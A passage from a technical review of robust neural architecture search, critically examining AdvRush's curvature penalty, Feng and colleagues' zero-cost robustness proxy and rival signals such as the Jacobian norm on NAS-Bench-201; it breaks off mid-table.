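Without any penalty, the search found a design with 52.03% accuracy under PGD, 1.6 points better than the DARTS network in the main comparison. Adding the penalty at its default strength raised accuracy by 1.0 point. So about 60% of the lead over DARTS under this attack came from something other than the curvature penalty, such as the search settings or luck.

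Each increase in γ raised accuracy under PGD slightly, as the curvature argument predicts, but a hundredfold increase added only one point. It added nothing under AutoAttack, where the default setting did best. All five penalised designs still did better under AutoAttack than any competitor in the main table. Mok and colleagues conclude that the method is not overly sensitive to γ as long as γ is small. At γ = 0.1, the penalty made the validation loss explode during the search, which is consistent with the drop in clean accuracy.

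The results are less favourable under normal training, where FGSM accuracy ranges from 47.5% to 56.6% and has no visible relation to γ. Three of the five penalised designs did worse than PDARTS and RACL, and two did worse than DARTS. The headline figure of 55.91% therefore describes one of the better designs AdvRush found, and the design found with γ = 0.02 scored seven points lower.

These six searches are also the closest the paper comes to repeating an experiment. Mok and colleagues did not rerun the default search with different random seeds, so we can't tell from their results how often a penalised search beats an unpenalised one, and a one-point difference between two single runs is weak evidence.

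Another gap in the causal chain is that the penalty flattened the supernet, while the claim concerns the finished network. For finished networks, Mok and colleagues plot the loss around an image in two directions. After both kinds of training, the surface for AdvRush looks smoother than the one for PDARTS. They don't report eigenvalues for the finished networks, which would have allowed a comparison across all twelve designs they trained from this search space.

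### Adversarial losses in the same supernet

Attacking the supernet during the search is a more direct way to look for robust designs. Mok and colleagues replaced the curvature penalty with an adversarial loss for α, while still training the weights on clean images. They used FGSM or seven-step PGD, with and without a warm-up. The table also gives the size of each design and how many of its 16 operations are separable convolutions. Ou, Feng and Sun (2024) point out in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* that separable convolutions have more parameters than any other operation in this search space.

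| Loss for α | Clean | 20-step PGD | Parameters | Separable convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, all 50 epochs | 83.04% | 48.76% | 2.9M | 2 |
| FGSM, all 60 epochs | 82.82% | 48.41% | 3.0M | 1 |
| FGSM, last 10 of 60 | 82.78% | 46.48% | 2.3M | 1 |
| PGD, all 50 epochs | 81.13% | 46.37% | 2.3M | 0 |
| PGD, all 60 epochs | 81.87% | 46.22% | 2.1M | 0 |
| PGD, last 10 of 60 | 82.26% | 46.81% | 2.3M | 1 |
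| AdvRush | 87.30% | 53.07% | 4.2M | 9 |

All six designs are worse than the one from plain DARTS, so the adversarial losses did harm. Mok and colleagues conjecture that the two levels of the optimisation conflict because the weights are fitted to clean images while α is fitted to attacked ones. They take the failure as support for the curvature penalty in particular.

Another of their searches counts against this explanation. It trained both the weights and α on PGD images, which removes the conflict, but the resulting design reached 46.87%, no better than the rest. The common factor may be a preference for small designs. A supernet is hard to fit to attacked images, so the search may have favoured operations that are easy to train, such as pooling and skip connections, over those that would be most robust after full training.

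Other groups have had more success with adversarial losses. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) trained each candidate separately on PGD images, with no supernet, and found a more robust design with far fewer parameters than its baseline. Ou and colleagues trained a supernet's weights on attacked images and updated α on both the clean and the adversarial loss, choosing the balance at every step so that the update reduced both. In the usual DARTS search space, their design reached 51.82% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, five points above the designs from Mok and colleagues' PGD searches and about one point below AdvRush.

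Ou and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing the search space. DARTS repeats one kind of normal cell throughout the network, but they let the cells in the last third differ from the earlier ones and kept that part narrower. This raised accuracy to 55.87% under PGD and 52.66% under AutoAttack. Their network performs about twice as many arithmetic operations per image as AdvRush's, so the comparison between the two is uneven.

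A method can also use neither curvature nor attacks during the search. *Robust Neural Architecture Search* (2023) penalises differences between the supernet's outputs on clean and noisy images. In the survey by Gambella and colleagues, the resulting architecture has 52.65% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, within half a percentage point of AdvRush's accuracy.

### Size and the choice of operations

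Mok and colleagues concluded that robust designs have fewer pooling and skip operations and more separable convolutions, and so tend to have more parameters. This describes the difference between AdvRush and the adversarial-loss searches well. Across the twelve designs they examined from the DARTS search space, parameter count has a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with accuracy under PGD, so ranking those designs by size would have predicted their robustness very well without measuring curvature.

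Most of that correlation comes from the gap between designs with 3 million parameters or fewer and larger ones. Among the five AdvRush designs, the two smallest are the most robust under PGD. Size also cannot explain why ResNet-18, with 11.2 million parameters, came last in the main comparison.

AdvRush and its closest competitor, PDARTS, have similar operation counts. Both have nine separable convolutions, and AdvRush has six pooling and skip operations where PDARTS has four. AdvRush still has 24% more parameters, presumably because of where the operations are placed. The network uses one cell 18 times and the other only twice, so a convolution in the first adds far more parameters.

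A fair test needs networks of equal size. *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity* (2020) warns that a design that looks worse than another in a supernet can turn out better when both have the same capacity. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) enlarged the AdvRush and RACL designs to about 33 million parameters by adding cells and channels, then compared them with a standard WideResNet of 36.5 million. All three networks perform about 5 billion operations per image. They trained each network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose loss balances clean against robust accuracy. The figures are AutoAttack accuracies averaged over three training runs.

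| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 51.66% | 25.26% |
| RACL, enlarged | 51.37% | 25.65% |
| AdvRush, enlarged | 52.90% | 25.27% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 54.42% | 26.75% |

On CIFAR-10, AdvRush still has an advantage of 1.2 to 1.5 points, several times the variation between training runs, which is the best evidence that the design itself is good. On CIFAR-100 the advantage disappears. Huang and colleagues designed RobustResNet-A1, in the last row, by hand after adversarially training more than 1,200 networks. It beats AdvRush on both datasets with 19.2 million parameters.

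Even this comparison tests a single AdvRush design, so it cannot show that the curvature penalty made the design good. Random designs of similar size from the same search space would be a better control, but Mok and colleagues tested none. Such designs might be hard to beat. *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) studied networks without adversarial training and found hand-made designs more robust than searched ones on large datasets and under strong attacks. But it also reported that an ensemble of randomly drawn DARTS designs improved accuracy under PGD by nearly 12%. Some of that gain may be due to combining several networks, so it is weak evidence about any single random design.

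### Reruns by other groups

In their comparison with earlier methods, Ou and colleagues list AdvRush at 85.59% on clean images and 49.28% under AutoAttack, which is 1.7 and 0.8 points below the original figures. They list RACL at 48.59% under AutoAttack, higher than its original figure. They do not explain these changes, but most of the other rows match the original table exactly, so the most likely reason is new training runs for these two designs. With these figures, AdvRush leads PDARTS, RobNet-free and RACL by only 0.7 to 0.8 points under AutoAttack.

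Wu and colleagues reran the search with the official AdvRush code on NAS-Bench-201, where they already had every design's accuracy after adversarial training. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of each method's choice.

| Method | Clean | 20-step PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 33.2% | 21.3% |
| AdvRush | 58.7% | 33.0% |
| Random search | 77.1% | 47.1% |
| Most robust design available | 79.4% | 48.2% |

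AdvRush improved on DARTS by almost 12 points but finished 14 points behind random search. Random search had a large advantage because in each run it looked up the robust accuracy of 150 designs and kept the best. Without the benchmark, training and attacking all 150 would take around 280 GPU-hours at the rate Wu and colleagues report. But AdvRush also chose a design with poor clean accuracy, so its failure was not specific to robustness.

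The warm-up may be the cause. DARTS searches are prone to a collapse in which the supernet comes to rely on skip connections and its validation accuracy stops predicting how well the final design performs. In NAS-Bench-201, the most robust designs have 3×3 convolutions on most edges. If the first 50 epochs had already shifted most of the weighting to skip connections, the penalty had only ten epochs to reverse the shift, and skip connections add no curvature for it to reduce.

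## Can curvature be read from an untrained network?

A zero-cost proxy measures every candidate with random weights, so only the selected candidate needs training. This avoids the warm-up that may have skewed AdvRush's search. Feng and colleagues built one such proxy by multiplying the gradient-sign curvature shortcut by a second quantity from neural tangent kernel theory.

### The neural tangent kernel

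The neural tangent kernel describes how training on one image changes a network's output on another. Suppose a network has a single output f, and a training step moves the weights θ so as to raise f on image x′. For a small step, the change in f on image x is proportional to the dot product of two weight gradients:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top\, \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

For N training images, these values form an N × N matrix. In an infinitely wide network the matrix stays constant during training, and the errors then shrink exponentially, at a separate rate along each eigenvector. Take two images whose kernel has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), with eigenvalues 3 and 1. The part of the error that the two images share shrinks to 5% after one unit of time, while the part in which they differ is still at 37%. The smallest eigenvalue, λmin, therefore limits how fast the whole error can fall:

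$$\|y-f_t(x)\|^2 \le \exp(-\lambda_{\min}(\Theta)\,t)\;\|y-f_0(x)\|^2$$

Here y holds the correct answers, f₀ is the untrained network and f_t is the network after training for time t. Everything on the right-hand side can be computed before training, so the kernel appeals to people designing zero-cost proxies. But real networks have finite width, and their kernels change during training. Wu and colleagues, who also use this theory, acknowledge that it cannot fully explain the success of practical networks.

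### From a bound to a score

Feng and colleagues replace each clean image x in the bound with an adversarial version x̂:

$$\|y-f_t(\hat x)\|^2 \le \exp(-\lambda_{\min}(\hat\Theta)\,t)\;\|y-f_0(\hat x)\|^2$$

The hat on Θ means the kernel uses the adversarial images too. A small right-hand side would guarantee a small loss on those images after training. But the same x̂ appears on both sides, so the inequality treats the adversarial images as a fixed training set. An attacker computes new ones against the trained network, and the inequality does not cover those.

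Two substitutions then remove x̂ from the right-hand side. The input curvature λmax takes the place of the initial adversarial loss, and the clean kernel takes the place of the adversarial kernel with its sign reversed, so that λmin(Θ) stands in for −λmin(Θ̂). A minus sign in front makes higher scores mean more robust designs:

$$R = -\exp(t\,k)\;\left\|\frac{\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)}{h}\right\|, \qquad k = \frac{1}{MN^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial\theta_m}\left(\frac{\partial f(x_j)}{\partial\theta_m}\right)^{\!\top}$$

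Feng and colleagues use k, the average entry of the clean kernel, as an estimate of the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. They compute it from N = 25 images and M = 11 layers, sampling 50 weights from each layer. The other settings are h = 50, t = 5×10⁶ and a batch size of 8. They describe t as the prediction epoch, but its value is far larger than a realistic number of training epochs, and they say that in practice it balances the two factors.

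Ranking designs by R is the same as ranking them by tk + log c, lowest first, where c is the measured curvature. If one design has k = 1.0×10⁻⁶ and another has k = 1.2×10⁻⁶, their values of tk are 5 and 6, so the first design ranks higher unless its curvature is more than 2.7 times that of the second.

### Curvature in place of the initial loss

Feng and colleagues justify the curvature factor with a theorem by Zhao and colleagues that compares trained networks of one design. As evidence that the gradient lines up closely enough with the most curved direction, they cite the values of 0.43 and 0.90 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured. Both values come from trained networks, but the score uses only random weights.

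The theorem's assumption of equal clean loss roughly holds before training. A ten-class network that gives every class about the same probability has a loss near log 10, or 2.30, whatever its design. But such a network misclassifies about 90% of images even without an attack, so its adversarial loss has little to do with robustness.

Substituting curvature for initial adversarial loss can change the ranking even if the two always put designs in the same order, because the score multiplies each by an exponential factor that varies between designs. Suppose designs A and B have initial adversarial losses of 2.4 and 2.5 and exponential factors of 0.5 and 0.4. The bounds are 1.2 and 1.0, so B ranks first because its bound is lower. If their curvatures are 1 and 10, the products become 0.5 and 4, and A ranks first.

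It is also unclear whether curvature at initialisation differs from slope. An untrained two-class ReLU network gives each class a probability near one half, so λmax is close to the squared gradient norm. Measuring curvature over a finite step h can still detect kinks further from the image, but their positions depend on random weights that training will change.

### The reversed kernel

The other substitution is harder to defend. Feng and colleagues observe that the clean-kernel term is associated with higher clean accuracy but lower adversarial accuracy, which they attribute to a conflict between the two. They conclude that the clean and adversarial kernels move in opposite directions.

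Their appendix offers a proof. It starts from a lower bound on λmin(Θ) and another on λmin(Θ̂), adds them together, and introduces a margin ξ to turn the inequality into an equation:

$$\lambda_{\min}(\hat\Theta) = -\lambda_{\min}(\Theta) + C + \xi$$

C collects the terms containing losses. Because ξ can differ for every network, the equation allows any relationship between the two eigenvalues, not just the negative one that the minus sign suggests. For example, if the eigenvalues were equal in every network, their correlation would be 1, and ξ = 2λmin(Θ) − C would satisfy the equation.

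The two kernels should be similar, since an adversarial image differs from the original by at most 8/255 per pixel value. A simpler explanation is that k does not measure the smallest eigenvalue, λmin. In the two-image example, the average entry is 1.5 and λmin is 1. Raising the off-diagonal entries from 1 to 1.9 raises the average to 1.95 but lowers λmin to 0.1. For each layer, the average entry is the squared length of the average weight gradient, so k mainly measures how large the gradients are and how closely they align across images.

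Clean and robust accuracy show little conflict when comparing designs, even if they trade off when training a single design. Across the 6,466 designs that Wu and colleagues adversarially trained, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 0.985. Clean accuracy after normal training had a correlation of 0.970 with that robust accuracy. The many weak designs in NAS-Bench-201 raise both correlations, and the clean and robust rankings agree less well near the top.

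Wu and colleagues' theory does not support the reversal. They derived error bounds for networks trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial losses. When training is purely adversarial, the bound on clean error depends on the kernel of adversarial images, and the bound on robust error depends on the kernel of images attacked twice. Neither depends on the kernel of clean images. Each guarantee improves as the smallest eigenvalue of its kernel increases. When they compared kernel scores with accuracy after adversarial training, scores from kernels of adversarial images tracked accuracy better than scores from the clean kernel.

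Feng and colleagues made the swap to avoid computing adversarial examples. But Wu and colleagues found that kernels built with FGSM generally tracked accuracy better than those built with PGD, and FGSM takes only one extra gradient per image. The score already contains an FGSM step, because x + hz moves every pixel value by the same amount in the direction of the gradient's sign.

The observation may be real whatever its cause. Feng and colleagues report it on 223 adversarially trained designs from the DARTS space and test the finished score on the same designs, so the sign of the kernel term was probably not an independent prediction.

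### How much does curvature contribute?

The study of t suggests that the kernel term does not determine the ranking alone, although the score's insensitivity to h could mean that it does. If it did, multiplying t by any positive number would not change the ranking. Instead, Kendall's tau was 0.29 at a hundredth of the default t, 0.33 at the default, 0.34 at ten times the default and 0.26 at a hundred times.

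If the default does balance the two factors, using a hundredth of it leaves almost pure curvature, so the curvature factor alone should have a tau of about 0.29. Feng and colleagues don't report that tau directly, but they do report the kernel term alone, as an existing proxy called MGM. Its tau is −0.29, or 0.29 with the sign reversed. The two factors would then be about equally informative, and combining them adds around 0.04 to tau, which is about as much as chance can move it with only 223 networks.

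The same design also came first at every value of t, whichever factor had more weight. Both factors grow with the size of a network's gradients, so they may largely repeat each other. That would also explain why h made little difference. If some untrained designs have much larger gradients than others, the difference between two of their gradients will also be larger at almost any step size. The second factor seems to matter, but it may be another measure of slope.

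The curvature factor appears more useful in a search experiment. Using the reversed kernel term alone, Feng and colleagues found a DARTS design that reached 80.4% accuracy on clean images and 49.1% under twenty-step PGD after adversarial training. Using the full score, they found one that reached 83.7% and 52.0%. The 2.9-point gain under PGD is large for this search space, but the comparison relies on a single search with the kernel term alone. They did not search with the curvature factor alone.

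### A search in 25 minutes

For their main result, Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random designs from the DARTS search space, scored each one and adversarially trained the design with the highest score. Scoring took 0.017 GPU-days, or about 25 minutes on one RTX 2080 Ti, compared with the 0.7 GPU-days they list for AdvRush. That design reached 49.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the highest figure in their table.

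That table omits AdvRush, although five of its rows repeat Mok and colleagues' results exactly. Mok and colleagues reported 50.05% for AdvRush, which makes it effectively level with the new design. Ou and colleagues reported a lower figure for AdvRush, 49.28%, which would put the new design 0.7 points ahead.

The next table compares the two designs after adversarial training. The transfer row gives each network's accuracy on adversarial images generated against the other. Both figures in the transfer and ImageNet rows come from Feng and colleagues. The other AdvRush figures come from Mok and colleagues, so training settings may differ.

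| Dataset and test | Feng and colleagues' design | AdvRush |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 85.60% | 87.30% |
| CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD | 52.75% | 53.07% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 49.97% | 50.05% |
| CIFAR-10, transfer | 64.24% | 66.12% |
| CIFAR-100, 20-step PGD | 32.10% | 30.15% |
| SVHN, 20-step PGD | 91.64% | 91.14% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20-step PGD | 15.72% | 23.58% |
| ImageNet, 20-step PGD | 11.96% | 10.74% |

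AdvRush is slightly ahead of the new design on CIFAR-10 and far ahead on Tiny-ImageNet, but behind on the other three datasets. In the CIFAR-10 transfer attacks, it was also better at resisting adversarial images made with the two other networks tested. On ImageNet, Feng and colleagues trained both designs for only 30 epochs with a fast method, because standard adversarial training would have taken thousands of GPU-days. The new design's 1.2-point lead there may partly reflect that they ran a separate search on ImageNet, whereas the published AdvRush design was found on CIFAR-10.

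The Tiny-ImageNet result is the hardest to reconcile with a curvature proxy. The design kept 32.8% accuracy under FGSM but only 15.7% under twenty-step PGD, while PDARTS was less than two points less accurate under PGD than under FGSM. The design's large gap is a sign of a strongly curved loss, so low measured curvature before training did not lead to a flat loss afterwards.

The CIFAR-10 row also shows a good run, and Feng and colleagues say that reporting the best architecture is conventional in the field. Two further searches averaged 51.98% under twenty-step PGD and 82.9% on clean images. NASWOT, a zero-cost proxy designed for clean accuracy, averaged 51.5% in the same comparison, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so the advantage over it is uncertain.

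The proxy's clear advantage is speed. Feng and colleagues also tried the conventional method of adversarially training a supernet and using its weights to compare candidates. That took 8.5 GPU-days in total and found a design with 50.8% accuracy under PGD, 1.2 points below the design found with the proxy. When they used the proxy inside NASNet, an older search method based on reinforcement learning, search time fell from 2,000 GPU-days to 0.027 and the resulting design's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 53.2%. The time saved over AdvRush matters less to someone who wants a single network, because adversarially training the chosen design probably takes longer than either search.

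### Tests by another group

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRNAS*, tested the proxy on the designs that Wu and colleagues had adversarially trained. With a budget of 1,000 evaluations, a search using the proxy found a design with 47.0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 48.1% for the best design available and 33.0% for the one AdvRush found. This is good evidence that the proxy works outside the DARTS space and avoids the collapse that probably affected AdvRush there.

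It is weaker evidence for curvature. *TRNAS* lists 47.2% for SWAP and 47.1% for EigenNAS, two methods that search for accurate designs without using curvature or attacks. EigenNAS ranks untrained networks by the trace of the neural tangent kernel, and the theory behind it favours large kernels. Feng and colleagues' score favours small ones, yet it led to designs that were almost equally robust.

Yang and colleagues also timed the proxy at 4.7 seconds per design on an RTX 4090. At that rate, 1,000 designs would take 0.054 GPU-days, which is still very little but about three times the published figure, despite the newer chip. CRoZe, an earlier proxy that compares a network's behaviour on clean and perturbed images, took 2.0 seconds per design. Feng and colleagues had reported a much longer search for CRoZe than for their own method, so most of the difference in search time may come from how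 the searches were set up.

Some designs received identical scores of about −10¹⁰⁰ even though their robust accuracy differed by several points. Such a round number looks like a fallback value the program assigns when a calculation fails. With t at five million, even a modest increase in k makes the exponential overflow.

Yang and colleagues replace curvature and the kernel with R-Score, which combines how linearly an untrained network's activations behave with how consistent its features remain. Over 20 repeated searches in the DARTS space, the networks it selected averaged 52.96% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 0.38. This is about one point above the average of Feng and colleagues' two repeat searches.

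### Designs without skip connections

Feng and colleagues warn that their proxy may misjudge designs without skip connections, because such networks can suffer from vanishing gradients, in which the training signal fades before it reaches the early layers. When they scored 1,000 random DARTS designs, most of the top 100 had no skip connections, and the number of designs fell steeply as the count of skip connections rose.

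They explain that the score uses only initial weights and doesn't account for what skip connections do. The formula suggests a more direct cause. If a design's gradients vanish, both k and the measured curvature shrink, and R rises toward zero, its highest possible value. A network whose output barely depended on the image would get an almost perfect score. So the training difficulty that worries Feng and colleagues could itself raise the score.

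The preference is partly right. The top 100 also contained few pooling operations and many separable convolutions, like the robust designs that Mok and colleagues found. But in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the ten most robust designs mostly have a skip connection on one particular edge and convolutions elsewhere, so a search that avoided skip connections entirely would miss designs of this kind.

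The published winners avoided the worst effects of this flaw. Their normal cells have eight operations, of which two are skip connections in the CIFAR-10 design and one is in the ImageNet design. DARTS cells also take input from the two preceding cells, which gives the signal a shorter route even when a cell contains no skip connections. A larger search could be riskier, because scoring more designs raises the chance that the highest score is a result of the flaw.

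Feng and colleagues checked that the score can reject a bad operation. They added noise to the 3×3 separable convolution, which normally scores well, and repeated the search three times. The noisy operation appeared much less often. But noise in an operation also disturbs the gradients that the score compares, so detecting the noise is easier than recognising a design that will train badly.

A natural remedy would be to add a measure of trainability. *InTrain* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposed one and tested it as a predictor of clean accuracy. It multiplies the variety of a network's internal activations by a measure of gradient health, which is high when a gradient's entries vary widely relative to the largest one. This may not fix the problem here. Dividing every gradient by a thousand leaves the health measure almost unchanged, so uniformly fading gradients would still score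 as healthy. The measure also adds up over the network's parameters, so skip connections, which have none, contribute nothing to it directly.

### Is there anything to measure before training?

Mok and colleagues probably wouldn't have expected this proxy to work, since they call a randomly initialised supernet's loss landscape "void of useful information". Feng and colleagues take their curvature formula from Mok and colleagues' AdvRush paper but do not address this objection.

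The two claims are about different kinds of network. An untrained supernet mixes all the candidate operations in nearly equal shares, and its curvature with random weights may be a poor guide to which share AdvRush should increase. Feng and colleagues instead compare separate networks, each with its own operations. Random weights don't show what a network will learn, but its wiring is already in place and affects how strongly signals and gradients pass through it.

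Measurements on untrained networks carry some information about robustness after training. A tau of 0.33 on 223 networks is far more than chance would produce, and the choice of a nearly optimal design in Wu and colleagues' benchmark also supports this. Mok and colleagues' remark is wrong if it is taken to cover every untrained network and every measurement.

The remark could still be right about curvature alone. Proxies that ignore curvature did as well as this one in the same benchmark, and the curvature factor may mostly reflect the size of the gradients. Neither group measured the curvature of the same designs before and after training, which would show whether a design that starts out flat tends to stay flat.

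## How well does curvature rank architectures against other cheap signals?

Many signals could predict robustness, so curvature is worth using only if it ranks architectures better than other signals that take similar compute. Most tests use NAS-Bench-201, and their results depend heavily on whether the networks were trained normally or adversarially.

### The rival signals

The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian J, the matrix of class-score gradients, reflects how far a small change to the image can move the scores. DSRNA, a search method that Hosseini, Yang and Xie published in 2021, builds on this. As Jung and colleagues describe it, one version scores designs by a bound on the Jacobian norm, and the other by a certified lower bound, a distance from the image within which the label provably cannot change. Estimating the norm takes little compute. One backward pass multiplies Jᵀ by a random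 vector of length 1, and with ten classes, the squared Frobenius norm is ten times the average squared length of the result. Each pass computes one gradient, half as many as the gradient-sign curvature shortcut needs.

RACL limits the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can stretch a change to any input. For a chain of layers, multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound. A DARTS edge mixes several operations, and the mixture's constant is at most the weighted average of theirs. If a convolution with a constant of 4 has 70% of the weight and a skip connection with a constant of 1 has 30%, the mixture's constant is at most 3.1, and an even split lowers that limit to 2.5. Constraining the architecture parameters alone can therefore reduce the bound. The bound is very loose, since a factor of 3.1 per layer compounds to almost 7 billion over 20 layers, but a loose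 bound can still rank designs usefully.

CRoZe, a zero-cost proxy by Ha, Kim and Hwang, measures how closely an untrained network's features and gradients for perturbed images agree with those for clean images. It is meant to predict robustness to many kinds of perturbation, including adversarial attacks. Feng and colleagues point out that it has to generate adversarial examples, which takes extra compute. It also shares a weakness with curvature, because if a network barely responds to its input, its features for clean and perturbed images will agree almost perfectly.

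The newest signal comes from information theory. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, score a network by the largest eigenvalue of its Fisher information matrix:

$$F(x) = \sum_k p_k\, \nabla \log p_k\, (\nabla \log p_k)^\top = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J$$

Here p_k is the predicted probability of class k. For a small perturbation δ, ½δᵀFδ approximates how far the predicted probabilities move, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a ReLU network, the right-hand expression is exactly the input Hessian, so the Fisher norm equals λmax. The Fisher norm is a separate signal only when the activations are smooth, and it then leaves out the curvature of the class scores.

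The last signal is size, measured by parameter count or by FLOPs (the number of arithmetic operations per image), which takes almost no compute to obtain. Jung and colleagues scored each NAS-Bench-201 cell by counting 1 for each 1×1 convolution and 9 for each 3×3 convolution, which gives totals from 0 to 54. They found that designs with higher totals were generally more robust. However, size does not fully explain robustness, which varied by a factor of two among cells of equal size. In the design with the best clean accuracy, replacing one 3×3 convolution with average pooling raised mean adversarial accuracy even though it removed parameters.

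### Curvature across a whole search space

Jung and colleagues measured the Jacobian norm and λmax on all 6,466 distinct NAS-Bench-201 designs, once with random weights and once after normal training. They calculated Kendall's tau between each measurement and accuracy under FGSM, PGD, Square Attack and APGD (AutoAttack's version of PGD), at perturbation limits from 0.1/255 to 8/255.

The Jacobian norm tracked the ranking well under FGSM. Under the other attacks, it tracked the ranking well at small perturbation limits, but the relationship broke down as the limit grew, especially under APGD. λmax, the curvature measure, behaved much the same way, so it showed no clear advantage over the Jacobian norm, which is easier to compute. Jung and colleagues consider both a good first approximation but advise caution at larger perturbations.

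Feng and colleagues tested their score, which multiplies a curvature estimate by a kernel term, on the same trained networks and saw a similar pattern. At a limit of 0.1/255, tau was 0.38 under all four attacks. As the limit grew, tau rose as high as 0.47 under FGSM but fell under PGD. It fell to nearly zero under stronger APGD and Square attacks, and the lowest value in their results was −0.07.

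The tau of 0.38 at the weakest attack setting is little evidence that the score predicts robustness. The limit there is 0.1/255, a tenth of one grey level, so accuracy under attack is nearly the same as clean accuracy. That would explain why four very different attacks gave the same tau. The score here mainly predicts which designs classify clean images well.

Even accuracy under a real attack can be a poor guide to accuracy under a stronger one. Jung and colleagues ran searches that looked up either clean accuracy or FGSM accuracy for up to 300 designs and kept the best. The table shows average results over 100 runs of local search, the most successful method. All attacks have a perturbation limit of 1/255, and the top row gives the highest accuracy any design reached in each column.

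| Choice of design | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best available in each column | 94.7% | 69.2% | 58.9% | 54.0% |
| Search on clean accuracy | 94.7% | 64.0% | 41.2% | 18.7% |
| Search on FGSM accuracy | 93.9% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 23.2% |

Searching on FGSM accuracy found nearly the best design for FGSM, but under APGD that design kept less than half of the highest accuracy available. Curvature is therefore not the only signal that fails under APGD. The gap between PGD and APGD may come partly from the set-up. Jung and colleagues describe their PGD attack as pushing each image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, which is harder than reaching any wrong class.

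### Input Hessian or weight Hessian?

Jung and colleagues may have measured curvature with respect to the weights rather than the input. They describe λmax as the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, but they computed it with GradVis, a tool by Chatzimichailidis and colleagues for analysing optimisation surfaces during training. Those surfaces are functions of the weights, so such a tool would normally output an eigenvalue of the weight Hessian.

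The way Jung and colleagues averaged their results is also more consistent with the weight Hessian than the input Hessian. They reported the mean largest eigenvalue from ten batches of 256 images. A batch has one weight Hessian because its images share the same weights, whereas each image has its own input Hessian. They may have adapted the tool for inputs and averaged over images, but their paper does not describe doing so.

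However, the close match between λmax and the Jacobian norm is what we would expect if λmax came from the input Hessian. An untrained network gives each of the ten classes a probability near 0.1. The input Hessian's λmax is then about a tenth of the square of the Jacobian's largest singular value, computed after subtracting the average row from every row, so the two measurements should rank designs similarly. This evidence is also inconclusive, because the weight Hessian may also grow with the size of a network's gradients. The largest test of λmax as a ranking signal may therefore not concern input curvature.

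### Why strong attacks scramble the ranking

Feng and colleagues attribute the disappearing correlations to the networks having had only normal training. At 8/255, their accuracy is close to zero under PGD and even lower under APGD and Square Attack. With accuracies this low, the order of the designs is mostly noise, which no proxy can predict. For example, if one design classifies 5 of the 10,000 test images correctly and another classifies 8, the second ranks higher because of three images, and a different random start for the attack could reverse the order.

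Ranking by robust accuracy can also favor bad designs when accuracy under attack is near zero. In some cells, the deleted edges cut every path from input to output. A network built from such cells gives every image the same label, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10% whatever the attacker does. Under a strong attack, it would rank above a design with 94% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

Wu and colleagues report a milder case of the same reversal. They grouped their adversarially trained networks by the number of deleted edges in the cell, took the most robust design from each group, and attacked these designs with PGD at increasing limits.

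| Deleted edges | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 48.3% | 17.7% | 0.83% |
| 1 | 79.3% | 48.0% | 17.4% | 0.77% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 47.1% | 17.4% | 0.80% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 44.4% | 16.0% | 0.79% |
| 4 | 53.2% | 31.9% | 13.9% | 1.93% |

At a perturbation limit of 8/255, each additional deleted edge lowers robust accuracy. At 32/255, the design with four deleted edges has the highest robust accuracy, although it is by far the worst classifier, and the other four designs differ by at most six images classified correctly under attack. Normally trained networks reach this point at much smaller perturbation limits.

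Rankings under strong attacks also fail to carry over between datasets, as we would expect if they are mostly noise. Jung and colleagues found that accuracies under FGSM were positively correlated across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, but that correlations under the other attacks were close to zero or negative. Wu and colleagues found that adversarially trained architectures ranked similarly on the same three datasets.

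Curvature and the Jacobian norm describe only the immediate surroundings of an image. If this caused the failure at large limits, the scores should also fail under FGSM, which takes the full step. Instead, tau for Feng and colleagues' score rose under stronger FGSM attacks. FGSM leaves many networks with accuracy well above zero, so ranking them is still meaningful.

A search that will adversarially train its chosen architecture needs to rank candidates by their robustness after that training. Accuracy under FGSM, the weaker attack, after normal training predicts this ranking better than accuracy under PGD does. Wu and colleagues compared the two benchmarks with Spearman's rank correlation, which usually gives higher values than tau for the same agreement. Accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 after normal training had a correlation of 0.937 with accuracy under PGD after adversarial training, compared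 with 0.38 for accuracy under PGD after normal training. A proxy that tracks accuracy under FGSM but not under APGD may therefore still be useful. But clean accuracy after normal training had an even higher correlation, so a proxy can score well on this test just by separating good classifiers from bad ones.

### Fifteen proxies together

A single signal may not be enough to predict robustness. In *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023) trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 80% of the NAS-Bench-201 designs and used it to predict the accuracy of the rest. Its inputs were 15 proxies for each design, including λmax and the Jacobian norm from Jung and colleagues' dataset, parameter count, FLOPs, and several of other groups' scores for predicting clean accuracy.

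The table gives R² on CIFAR-10, the share of the variation in accuracy that the forest explained, with all attacks at 1/255. The last column comes from a forest that used only the most important proxy, either Jacov or Snip. Jacov compares an untrained network's Jacobians for different images and gives a higher score when the Jacobians are easier to tell apart. Snip estimates how much removing weights from the network would change the loss.

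| Accuracy to predict | All 15 proxies | Most important proxy alone |
|---|---|---|
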